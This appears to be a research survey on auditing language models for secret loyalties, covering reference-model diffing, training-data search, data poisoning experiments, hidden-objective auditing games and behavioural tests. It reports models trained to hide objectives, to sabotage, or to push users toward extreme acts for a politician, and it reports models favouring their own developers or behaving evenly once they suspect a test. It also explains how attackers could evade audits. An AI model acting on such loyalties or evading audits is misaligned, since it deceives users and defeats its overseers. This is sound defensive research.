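The DeepSeek model shows how much can depend on the choice of reference. According to LM Studio's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B GGUF*, the page for a compressed copy of the model, DeepSeek made it by post-training Alibaba's Qwen3 8B Base on reasoning text from DeepSeek's own larger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. Alibaba's assistant, Qwen3-8B, comes from the same base, so the two models are siblings.

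Jiralerspong and Bricken found a party-alignment feature in each sibling by comparing that sibling with an American model. If an auditor had compared the siblings with each other, the crosscoder could well have treated the feature as shared, and an auditor who read only the reserved features would have missed it. The same could happen if an auditor compared either sibling with Qwen3 8B Base and the base already has the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken report no comparison within the family, so this is an inference from the models' descent and two separate results.

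The two features may also have arisen separately, one from Alibaba's post-training and the other from DeepSeek's reasoning text, rather than from the common base. In that case, comparing either model with the base might still reveal its feature. The features also come from separate dictionaries, so they might control similar behavior without being the same internally.

*R1dacted* (2025) gives a reason not to assume that such traits pass from one model to the next. It describes tests of six earlier models that DeepSeek had trained on text from R1, its main reasoning model. The six models censored only 0.15–0.30% of 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. Rates were low for both the four Qwen models and the two Llama models, so neither training on R1's text nor descending from a Qwen model was enough to pass on the censorship. However, the test counted refusals and formulaic pro-China answers, so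 it could have missed a subtler slant.

### Favoritism common to unrelated models

Choosing a reference model from another family avoids shared weights, but unrelated developers collect much of the same web text. Waight and colleagues' findings on state media are probably the best example of the shared bias that can result. Several companies' models described China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. An auditor who compared two of those models in Chinese would see only how much more favorably one described the government than the other.

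*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors were highly correlated on three datasets, even between models with different architectures and providers. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) concerns something closer to a bias. When four models from competing organizations answered questions about 300 writing systems, they tended to overattribute the same properties to them, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.855 to 0.952. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared bias than they appear, because the paper defines error as the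 forecast probability minus the outcome. Three models that always answered 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. None of this work measured favoritism toward a company or a state, but it makes another developer's model hard to treat as an independent reference.

Comparing the suspect with several unrelated models wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose each model's tilt is a common part $c$, from text that everyone uses, plus a part $u$ of its own. The suspect's difference from the average of $n$ references is

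$$(c + u_S) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c + u_j) = u_S - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j.$$

Using more references makes the average of the $u_j$ steadier, which helps measure what is specific to the suspect, but what the suspect shares with the references cancels no matter how many there are.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. An insider who tampers with one company's data should affect only that company's models, so a model from another company is a good reference. Someone who plants text on the open web might affect many developers' models, and the same comparison would then miss much of the effect. An insider's implant could also spread if other developers train on text written by the affected model. Draganov and colleagues found that preferences can pass between model families through such text in fine-tuning, so an implant could in principle reach a reference that shares no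 weights with the suspect.

### Retraining on inspected data

Someone with enough money could build a reference model by inspecting the suspect model's training corpus, removing any documents that might have caused the favoritism, and training a new model on the rest from random weights, with the same architecture and procedure. Tice and colleagues used a similar design when they pretrained models on the same general text and varied only the material about AI. Using a retrained reference to check for a suspected loyalty remains untested.

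This comparison is appealing because the difference between the two models has a fairly clear meaning. Suppose the suspect picks company A 62% of the time and the retrained model does so 55% of the time. The removed documents then probably account for about 7 points of the 12-point tilt toward A, and the other 5 come from something the two models still share. That could be harmless text about A's products, or planted text that the inspection missed. If the retrained model also picked A 62% of the time, the auditor would learn only that the removed documents weren't responsible.

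The two models would also share any tampering outside the corpus, such as in the training code. If the auditor rebuilds the corpus with the developer's filtering model, a biased filter could bias both models. Training the reference from random weights does at least exclude anything the suspect inherited from an ancestor's weights, which no checkpoint from the suspect's own run can do.

A retrained reference model should have fewer differences unrelated to a loyalty than a model from an unrelated developer, but it would still have some. Training from a different random initialization produces different internal directions, so comparing weights would be of little use, and the auditor would need a crosscoder to match features between the models. Removing documents from the training data also removes any harmless knowledge they contained. To estimate how much of a difference is due to chance,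 the auditor could train a second model on the same inspected data and compare the two retrained models.

Most auditors could not afford to repeat all of base training. Repeating only the later stages would be far cheaper, and might be worthwhile if the auditor suspected an insider with access to mid-training, but the new model would keep everything the suspect model had learned before those stages. Training a much smaller model on the full corpus would also save money, but a small model might not acquire a disposition that a larger one does.

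### A model from before the motive

A reference model can also avoid a planted influence if its training data are too old to contain it. The Pythia models were trained on a collection dating from 2020, so nobody could have put text into it to promote a company founded in 2023. Using such a model to look for favoritism is also untested, and when the principal is new, the basic problem is that the model's training data contain nothing about it.

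The older model knows nothing about the principal. A recent model that says good things about a successful new company may be repeating what independent reviewers wrote, and the older model can't show how favorable a fair description would be. The auditor could add a rival B of the same age as a matched control and compute

$$(S_A - S_B) - (R_A - R_B),$$

where $S$ is the suspect's rating of each company and $R$ is the older model's. But if the older model has heard of neither company, the second bracket is only noise. The auditor is left with the suspect's own ratings of A and B and could have obtained them without a reference.

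An older reference model can supply a more useful baseline when the principal was already well known but acquired a motive later, such as an established company that has since begun to sell AI systems. If the older model picks the company 52% of the time and the suspect model picks it 62% of the time, the increase could reflect an implanted loyalty. But the company's products may also have improved in the meantime, so the auditor would still need to compare it with matched rivals whose reputations changed in a similar way.

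It may be hard to say when the motive began. Governments controlled their media long before chatbots existed, and an older model could have picked up a bias from that coverage without anyone intending to influence AI. An older model also differs in size, ability and style. A weak model might pick each company about half the time because it can't tell them apart, and an auditor could mistake its ignorance for neutrality. Of the four substitutes, this one probably adds the most innocent differences.

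### Choosing a reference for a particular suspicion

The best reference model depends on how the favoritism might have entered. The following table, which is based on analysis rather than experiments, lists when the difference between the two models would include the favoritism. Even then, an auditor might not recognize it.

| Possible source | Checkpoint at the end of pretraining | Unrelated developer's model | Model retrained from random weights | Model with older data |
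|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider's documents in mid-training | Yes | Yes, unless it learned from the suspect's outputs | If the inspection removed them | Yes |
| Text planted across the web during pretraining | No | If its developer didn't collect the text | If the inspection removed it | If the text is newer than its data |
| Weights inherited from a biased model | No | If it has a different ancestor | Yes | If it has a different ancestor |
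| Pretraining text written by a biased model | No | If it didn't train on similar text | If the inspection removed it | If the text is newer than its data |

Using several references can also help locate the source. Suppose the suspect favors A by 12 points more than two unrelated models do, but no more than its own checkpoint from the end of pretraining does. The favoritism then probably entered during pretraining or came with inherited weights, and it isn't something all three models absorbed from the web. The cause could still be innocent, since the suspect's developer may have collected more text from A's home country.

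## What can the training data show?

An auditor who can search a model's training data doesn't need a clean reference checkpoint. If text favoring company A is in the pretraining data, the model was trained on it before the base checkpoint, regardless of what a comparison of checkpoints shows. The auditor still has to find that text among billions of documents and show that it affected the model.

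### Searching for phrases and near copies

The simplest search starts from a known phrase, such as a slogan or a sentence from a press release. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. A program can find the first and the last by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 42 steps for each. Their positions in the list give the number of occurrences, so the program doesn't need to read the documents.

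Exact search fails when someone changes a few words. Near-duplicate search allows for this by breaking each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the sets of runs in two documents, their similarity is

$$J(D_1, D_2) = \frac{|D_1 \cap D_2|}{|D_1 \cup D_2|},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Since 3.2 billion documents form about five quintillion pairs, practical tools compare short numerical fingerprints of the documents instead. This would find a press release that hundreds of websites had reprinted with small edits.

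A measure that covers whole documents would miss a short passage repeated on otherwise different pages. When Graf and colleagues simulated a developer's data pipeline, removing duplicate documents did not change how much planted text got through. They also had a language model rewrite the text, as some developers do to make synthetic training data, and about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. An auditor searching for the original wording might find none of it, even though most of the claims were still there.

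Both searches also require knowing what to look for. Waight and colleagues could search web text for Chinese state media because they had the original articles. An auditor who only suspects that a model favors A may have no comparable source text.

### Counting favorable mentions

The alternative is to collect every document that mentions A or one of its matched controls, classify each as favorable, unfavorable or neutral, and compare the totals. Ceron and colleagues describe a similar corpus search, in which another team extracted documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases and found that the documents' stances correlated strongly with models' stances.

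To study political content, Ceron and colleagues drew a random sample of about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus. Sampling works for a subject as broad as migration policy, but a company mentioned in 20,000 of 3 billion documents would appear in only about three of the sampled documents. To find mentions of a single company, the auditor has to search the whole corpus for its name.

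Classifying the documents introduces errors. Ceron and colleagues' classifier recognized 75% of the right-leaning articles in a set of news articles labeled by people, but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. A similar imbalance between two companies could create a false tilt in the counts or hide a real one. The team checked their result by counting articles from news outlets with known leanings, which required no classifier, and found a tilt in the same direction.

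If the classifier is a language model, as theirs was, it may share the favoritism the auditor is looking for and label praise of A as neutral. The auditor can test for this by swapping the names of A and a rival in some of the documents and checking whether the labels change.

The next thing to examine is where the favorable documents come from. If source $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of them, a standard measure of concentration is

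$$H = \sum_i s_i^2,$$

and $1/H$ gives the effective number of sources. Ten sources with equal shares have an effective number of ten. If one source dominates, the number approaches one, however many small sources there are.

### A suspicious pattern

In this invented example, company A and its controls each appear in 20,000 documents. A count of mentions would find nothing unusual.

| | Company A | Typical control |
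|---|---|---|
| Documents mentioning the company | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Favorable documents | 8,000 (40%) | 5,000 (25%) |
| Of these, from three linked websites | 3,200 | 0 |
| Of these, from other websites | 4,800 from 480 sites | 5,000 from 500 sites |

The training data contains 60% more favorable documents about A than about the control, and three websites with the same owner account for the whole excess. If every website supplies an equal number of documents within its group, the effective number of sources is 500 for the control's favorable documents and about 18 for A's, or only 6 if the auditor counts the three linked sites as one. Without those sites, 29% of the documents about A would be favorable, close to the control's 25%.

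This pattern justifies an inquiry, but it could have many innocent explanations. The owner might publish a trade magazine for A's customers, or the crawler that gathered the data might have collected an unusually large share of one site's archive. Even if A secretly paid for the praise, it may have wanted to influence shoppers and never thought about language models. In that case the model would favor A, but it would not have a secret loyalty. An auditor who runs the same check on a thousand companies should also expect a few to look strange by chance.

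The auditor could next find out when the sites appeared, who runs them, and whether anyone at the developer made an exception to let them through the filters. How often each document appeared in training also matters, because developers sometimes repeat selected material. None of this would show whether the documents changed the model, so the auditor would still have to test whether it favors A and whether removing the documents from training changes that.

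A patient attacker could also avoid the pattern by spreading text across pages that belong to other people, so that counting by website reveals little. Graf and colleagues considered this case. They suggest comparing successive snapshots of a page and treating newly added user content as riskier, which works only if the developer has kept the page's history.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

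The auditor can also start from a suspicious answer and look for the training documents it may have come from. OLMoTrace does this by finding the longest passages in an answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages that are long or contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely they match the conversation. For answers averaging 458 tokens, this takes about 4.5 seconds. The search covers every training stage, so a match can also show whether the text was used in training before the base checkpoint.

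Liu and colleagues warn that a training document that matches a model's answer didn't necessarily cause it. If a model recommends A's printers, the longest match may be a stock phrase about print quality that appears in reviews of every brand. The documents that led the model to recommend A might share no wording with its answer.

Tests on computer code show how easily changes in wording defeat this method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests of OLMoTrace on copied code with changed names. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token fragments, which rarely contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method's, because each new name broke the match into short pieces found in many documents.

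Influence functions come closer to the causal question. They estimate how the loss on an answer $x$, which is high when the model finds the answer unlikely, would change if a training document $z$ had counted slightly more:

$$I(z, x) = -\nabla L(x)^{\top} H_L^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The two gradients $\nabla L$ show how small changes in the model's weights would affect the losses on the answer and the document. The matrix $H_L$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative value means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

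For a model with 32 billion weights, $H_L$ would have about $10^{21}$ entries, so any practical method has to approximate it. In 2025, Liu and colleagues judged influence functions intractable for trillion-token training data. An auditor could calculate influence only for a shortlist, such as the 3,200 documents in the example, but the shortlist has to come from an earlier search. If the preference came from thousands of documents, the influence of each might also be too small to stand out.

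### A hidden objective and its documents

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known test of an audit with access to training data, a game in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model's hidden objective was to produce whatever reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models score an assistant's answers during training, and their fictional flaws in this game included favoring chocolate in recipes.

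In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain that the original researchers instilled the objective in stages. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 such flaws, to simulate additional pretraining. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make it exploit the flaws and hide that it was doing so. If an auditor had used a checkpoint saved after the document training as the reference, both models being compared would have been trained on the documents. The comparison might have revealed the new behavior, but the later training data would not have included the documents that explained it.

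Sheshadri and colleagues note in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model, while the other three could also inspect its weights and training data. The successful teams' methods included examining the model's internal features, adversarial questioning and searching the training data. Because they had several kinds of access at once, the result can't show how much the data alone contributed.

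Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later, automated version of the game, in which an AI investigator could chat with the same model, examine its internal features and search its training data by meaning instead of exact wording. A single investigator solved the game in 13% of runs, and combining the findings of many raised this to 42%. The researchers found that the interpretability tools and the search by meaning were key to success. However, they had developed the investigator on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

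Data access was especially valuable here because the flaws were invented. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that outside reviewers can't recognize such flaws from a model's answers alone. An odd recipe looks like a mistake until someone finds a document claiming that reward models like chocolate. The game also made the search easier because the documents openly described the behavior and its cause. Someone using training data to promote company A would have no reason to include a document explaining the plan.

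The open replication used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and taught the second stage with preference training instead of reinforcement learning. Its researchers did not repeat the game with human teams, but they found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the synthetic documents. An auditor might use such a feature to search a corpus for text related to a suspicious behavior, even if the two have no wording in common. But this feature was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led a team to the answer.

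Other work on the replicated model suggests that finding many of its learned behaviors is easier than finding the objective that causes them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports on an add-on trained to make models describe their own learned behaviors. With the add-on, the replicated model described 16 of the 52 behaviors but never the objective.

Anthropic ran another blind game in January 2026 with three models trained to sabotage work inside the company and two ordinary models. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three sabotage models and flagged neither of the ordinary ones. The sabotage models were not trained to conceal themselves, so the game tested basic competence more than the ability to find a secret.

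### Retraining with and without the documents

An auditor can test whether suspicious documents cause a preference by training one small model with them and another without them, keeping everything else the same. Graf and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with planted text favoring one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on supervised data that contained none of the planted text. The largest took about nine hours to pretrain on four nodes of high-end processors, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

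The team measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to text favoring the chosen company. The unaltered models did so 51–57% of the time, so comparing the altered models with 50% would have credited the planted text with tilts that came from elsewhere. The table gives the difference from an unaltered model of the same size, in percentage points:

| Model size | 0.001% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.1% planted, after |
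|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The experiment shows clearly that the planted text caused the preference in the base models, but it is much less useful for predicting the effect in larger models. With the smallest amount of planted text, the effect on the base models grew with model size, so a test on the 65-million-parameter model would have underestimated the effect in larger ones. With the largest amount, the effect after fine-tuning shrank with size, so a test on the same small model would have overestimated it. Nobody knows whether either trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. The scores also rest on only 20 test questions per pair of companies, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

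Part of the growth in the base models may have come from training the larger ones on more planted text. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.001% of the training data was about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

Suppose the original corpus has six trillion tokens, and an auditor who wants to test the 3,200 suspicious documents from the example can train on only six billion. Keeping the documents' share the same would leave about three of them, while keeping them all would make their share a thousand times larger. Souly and colleagues' backdoors depended on the number of documents, but Draganov and colleagues' transferred preferences depended on the share, so it is unclear how to scale down a test for a preference for a company learned from web text.

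A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one, because it shows that the documents can cause the preference. If the documents don't affect the small model, they could still affect a larger one that understands them better.

### What an auditor could still miss

A person reading one document a minute would need about 6,000 years to read the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. AI models can process text much faster, and one experiment suggests that they can recognize data meant to create a loyalty.

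Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models to encourage some users to take extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100 from each training set. It identified loyalty examples even when they made up only 3.125% of the data, but as that share fell, more of the conversations it rated most concerning were harmless.

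A share of about 3% is very large for pretraining data, and encouragement of political violence is easier to notice than praise for a printer. Suppose a monitor caught all 3,200 suspicious documents in the example but also flagged one in every thousand ordinary ones. In a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, it would raise about 3.2 million false alarms, or a thousand for each suspicious document.

Some harmful data may not look suspicious even to a judge that knows what to look for, as Draganov and colleagues found with transferred preferences. In such cases, an auditor could learn more from knowing which model wrote a document than from reading it.

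Synthetic data often destroys that information. If a developer has a model rewrite the documents from the three linked websites, the new versions may list only the developer's own pipeline as their source. The records would then no longer show that the sources were concentrated, even though the rewritten documents would still contain many of the original claims. To trace the sources, the auditor would need a record linking each rewritten document to its original and to the model that rewrote it.

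Access is a more basic obstacle, because companies with leading commercial models rarely publish their training data. Liu and colleagues note that their tool can work for any model whose provider holds the full training data. A company could in principle let auditors search the data without giving them a copy, though the auditors would still depend on the company to index all of it.

Even complete access to the training data would not establish whether a model shows favoritism, because the same data can produce different models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that, of the kinds of access it considers, only access to the trained model avoids this problem. The data can suggest a possible cause of favoritism and what to test, but measuring the favoritism requires testing the model.

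### Davidson's Plan A and Plan B

These limits raise the question of how much effort developers should put into recording their training data. Tom Davidson addresses it in Forethought's January 2026 research note on data poisoning, which describes two plans for preventing secret loyalties. Under both, a company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for another and audits the finished model's behavior and internals. Plan A also requires the company to track all training data in a tamper-proof way, while Plan B does not.

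Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient in the long run. If the record is incomplete, an attacker can add data that no filter examines and no auditor can look up later. Auditors then have to find the loyalty in the finished model, where it might activate only in response to an arbitrary password. He also expects models to get better at keeping secrets as they become more capable, which would make audits of the model alone less reliable. He thinks companies should use Plan B at most temporarily, while they put Plan A in place.

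He would still put about 55% of the research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A, because companies may not have built the tracking systems in time if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The remaining 5% would go to an even weaker Plan C, in which companies audit models but don't reliably prevent swaps.

His case against Plan B rests on argument rather than experiment, but it fits well with the limits of model diffing. Under Plan B, an auditor with only the finished model and its base checkpoint has no record of what shaped the base. Plan A would supply that record if it covered the whole lineage, including any earlier model whose weights the developer had started from.

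The data would still be hard to interpret under Plan A. Davidson notes that an attacker with access to a half-trained model could use it to create data that looks innocent. He suggests that companies be especially careful with data generated during training and add it only after tracking and vetting its origin. He adds that if attackers can test their data against a company's filters, the company may have to keep the details of those filters from most of its own staff. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend auditable records of what data developers used and where it came from, but they consider data auditing, like the other defenses they describe, significantly underdeveloped.

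A tamper-proof record of the training data would be useful even if every filter failed, because auditors could search it later, once the model's behavior gave them something specific to look for. They would still need proof that the record matched the data the company used.

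## What can tests of the model alone show?

An auditor can measure favoritism in a finished model without knowing when it was introduced. For example, the model's answers can show that it treats company A better than comparable companies, whether the preference entered during pretraining or on the last day of fine-tuning. The test doesn't compare the model with a reference model, which might share the preference and so hide it. But the auditor has to test the right entity, in a situation where the preference affects the model's behavior.

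### Swapping the name

The simplest test gives a model the same task several times and changes only a name. One version asks the model to assess a bid from company A, and the others ask about an identical bid from each of the matched controls $B_1, \dots, B_k$. If $s_i(e)$ is the score that entity $e$ gets in task $i$, then

$$D_i = s_i(A) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_i(B_j), \qquad t = \frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt{n}},$$

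where $\bar D$ is the average difference over $n$ tasks and $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If the model treats A like its controls, $t$ will fall between about −2 and 2 in 95% of audits. The quality of the bid cancels out, so only the effect of the name remains.

When the model has to choose between A and one rival, the auditor can simply count how often it picks A. Suppose it really does so at a rate $p$. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about

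$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent questions.

| The model's preference | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Picks A 62% of the time | 134 |
| Picks A 55% of the time | about 780 |
| Picks A 52% of the time | about 4,900 |
| Picks A 62% of the time in 1% of situations, and 50% otherwise | about 1.4 million |

An auditor with no particular suspect could screen a thousand companies. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the auditor would need a stricter threshold and about 410 questions per company to find a 62% preference, or 410,000 in all. A large developer could run that many. The preference in the last row of the table is harder to detect, because it rarely operates and so almost disappears in the average. An auditor who knew which 1% of situations triggered the preference would again need only 134 questions.

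The questions also have to be independent. An auditor learns more from asking ten different questions once each than from asking one question ten times. Half of the questions should name the rival first, because a model may favor whichever company comes first. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand preference, warns that measures based on short prompts can fail to predict how a model behaves in realistic use. For example, a model that shows no preference between two brands when asked a quick question might still favor one when it researches and places an order.

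### Models and their own developers

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models are more lenient toward the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 question templates. Other language models then scored how favorable each answer was, without being given the name of the model that wrote it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

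A raw average would be misleading, since some models are more positive about everything and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore fitted

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{story}} + \gamma_{\text{judge}} + \nu_{\text{template}} + \theta_c\,\chi + \varepsilon.$$

$Y$ is the favorability score, and the terms after the overall mean $\mu$ adjust for the model, story, judge and template. The variable $\chi$ is ½ when a story concerns the model's own developer and −½ otherwise, so $\theta_c$ measures how much more company $c$'s models favor their own company than other companies. It would be 1 if they were as favorable as possible to their own company and as unfavorable as possible to all the others.

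| Developer | Extra favor to itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence for the first four companies is strong. To see how large $\theta_c$ could get by chance, the researchers shuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times, and almost none of the shuffles produced a value as large as the real one. In one of the most favorable answers, Grok 4.3 discussed a blog post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts and advised the user to change nothing, because xAI had already fixed the problem.

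This study still relies partly on reference models, because it uses the responses of other companies' models to help estimate how bad each story is. If every company's models were equally lenient toward xAI, the story term would absorb that leniency and xAI's $\theta_c$ would be zero. Shared favoritism therefore cancels here, much as in model diffing. Giving one model the same story with only the company's name changed would avoid this, although the model might still recognize a famous scandal.

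*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a test closer to that design. Models read a post and estimated how likely large language models are to lead to artificial general intelligence. The posts differed only in which company they tagged. Tagging OpenAI made no difference to the estimates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged its developer, Google.

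Finke and Casper also tested GPT-5.5, along with two older OpenAI models. Perhaps its favoritism depends on the task. But it may simply have little favoritism, because for all four companies whose models clearly showed favoritism, the newest model tested showed the least.

### Why a tilt doesn't show intent

Finke and Casper say their results don't show why the models favored their developers. A company might have trained its model to protect its reputation, or the favoritism might be a side effect of training on employees' writing, which probably praises the company more than outsiders' writing does. They also consider that a model may have developed the aim of protecting its developer without anyone directly causing it. All of these could produce the same $\theta_c$, so measuring it can't distinguish a secret loyalty from accidental favoritism.

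A model's preference for a company can even depend on what the model has just read about itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were a different company's model, and their preference between the two companies reversed. When told that they were "Kingo", a fictional model, they strongly preferred Ramp AI, the company that had supposedly trained it. Ramp AI was also fictional, so nobody could have implanted a loyalty to it.

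An auditor can use this effect to investigate why a model favors A. If the model stops favoring A when the system prompt names another company as its developer, the preference probably follows from its assigned identity. If it still favors A under every identity, that explanation fails, and the auditor should look harder for another. Neither result shows whether the preference was intended, since someone could have deliberately trained the model to favor whichever company it identifies as its developer.

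A lack of tilt is also ambiguous, because a strategically loyal model that recognized a test could give even-handed answers until the test was over. In at least 23 of the answers that Finke and Casper collected, Claude models raised the possibility that they were being tested, for example on whether they would believe fabricated documents about Anthropic.

### A narrow loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger also used their loyal models to test how well an audit works when there is a loyalty to find. The models were versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They encouraged extreme action only if the user already leaned that way and the action would benefit one particular politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions, at most 2.5% of those where the user was not extreme, and at most 1% of those where the action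 would benefit a different politician.

The researchers gave auditors five levels of knowledge and tried five ways of getting the model to reveal the loyalty: asking about it directly, writing the start of the model's reply, writing the start of its private notes, dropping the chat format, and letting the model write both sides of the conversation. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, out of 150 for each model at each level of knowledge.

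| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Original models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| What activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whom it serves | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

Knowing the condition that activates the loyalty did not help auditors who lacked the politician's name. Auditors who knew the name but not the condition drew the loyalty out in 21 of 450 answers across the three models. This is an improvement on zero, but an auditor who asked only a few questions would probably still miss the loyalty. A result of 0 out of 150 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

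Models under pressure often invent loyalties, so the researchers checked by hand every answer that an AI judge had flagged. Of the 106 flagged answers, only 71 were real. An auditor who accepted a confession without checking it could easily accuse the wrong principal or a model with no loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model to look for bad behavior. At the first four levels of knowledge, Petri's scores barely separated the loyal models from the originals. With full knowledge, Petri found the loyal behavior in 40–50% of its conversations with the loyal models, but it found similar behavior in 70% of its conversations with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model. That model had no loyalty and was presumably just bad at refusing harmful requests.

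Matched controls help distinguish the two explanations. Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the principal. With full knowledge of the loyalty, the five direct techniques succeeded in 18% of attempts for the real principal and 4–8% for the others, but there were only 50 attempts per politician, so the confidence intervals overlap. Three of Petri's four scores also separated the principal from the others. When Petri was given the principal but not the activating condition, its scores did not differ meaningfully between the politicians.

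The result also depends on which politicians serve as controls. One less selective version of the model displayed the loyal behavior for some other politicians too, mainly those politically similar to the principal. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations for one of these, and in none of 11 for another politician. Using only the first as a control would hide much of the loyalty, while using only the second would leave it visible. An auditor should therefore include some controls that closely resemble the suspected principal and some that don't.

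Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of principal and activating condition, but they consider an exhaustive search too expensive. With 100 principals, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, an auditor would need 100,000 conversations. The table on knowledge levels suggests that correctly guessing only the principal or only the condition would usually not be enough.

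These loyalties were added after the base checkpoint, and the original Qwen models were available as clean controls. The experiment therefore tests the audit methods but provides no direct evidence of how an early implant would behave. None of the methods needs an earlier checkpoint, so an auditor could also use them on an early implant, though it is unknown whether they would succeed more often. A loyalty from pretraining might be broader and easier to trigger, or it might be so much a part of the model's usual behavior that no answer looks strange.

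### Knowing about a company and acting for it

Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors will probably also need to examine the model's internals. This is difficult because every capable model has detailed internal representations of famous companies and politicians. A model may represent A in far more detail than A's rivals because A is larger. Evidence of a loyalty would have to show that A influences decisions in which it should have no part.

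For example, suppose a model reviews software for one of A's rivals, and nothing in the task mentions A. The model normally finds 70% of the serious errors. When an auditor suppresses its internal representation of A, it finds 90%, but suppressing its representation of any other company leaves the rate at 70%. This would be much stronger evidence of loyalty to A than finding that the model represents A in detail, because it would show that the representation of A had been making the model work less well for the rival.

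To run such a test, the auditor needs a way to find the representation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, which identifies words that a model is disposed to say now or later, even if they never appear in its answer. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, and averages this over many positions in a thousand texts:

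$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. Multiplying any activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

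where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a related lens to put the difference between two checkpoints into words. The version here reads the activations of a single model, so a disposition inherited from an early checkpoint doesn't cancel.

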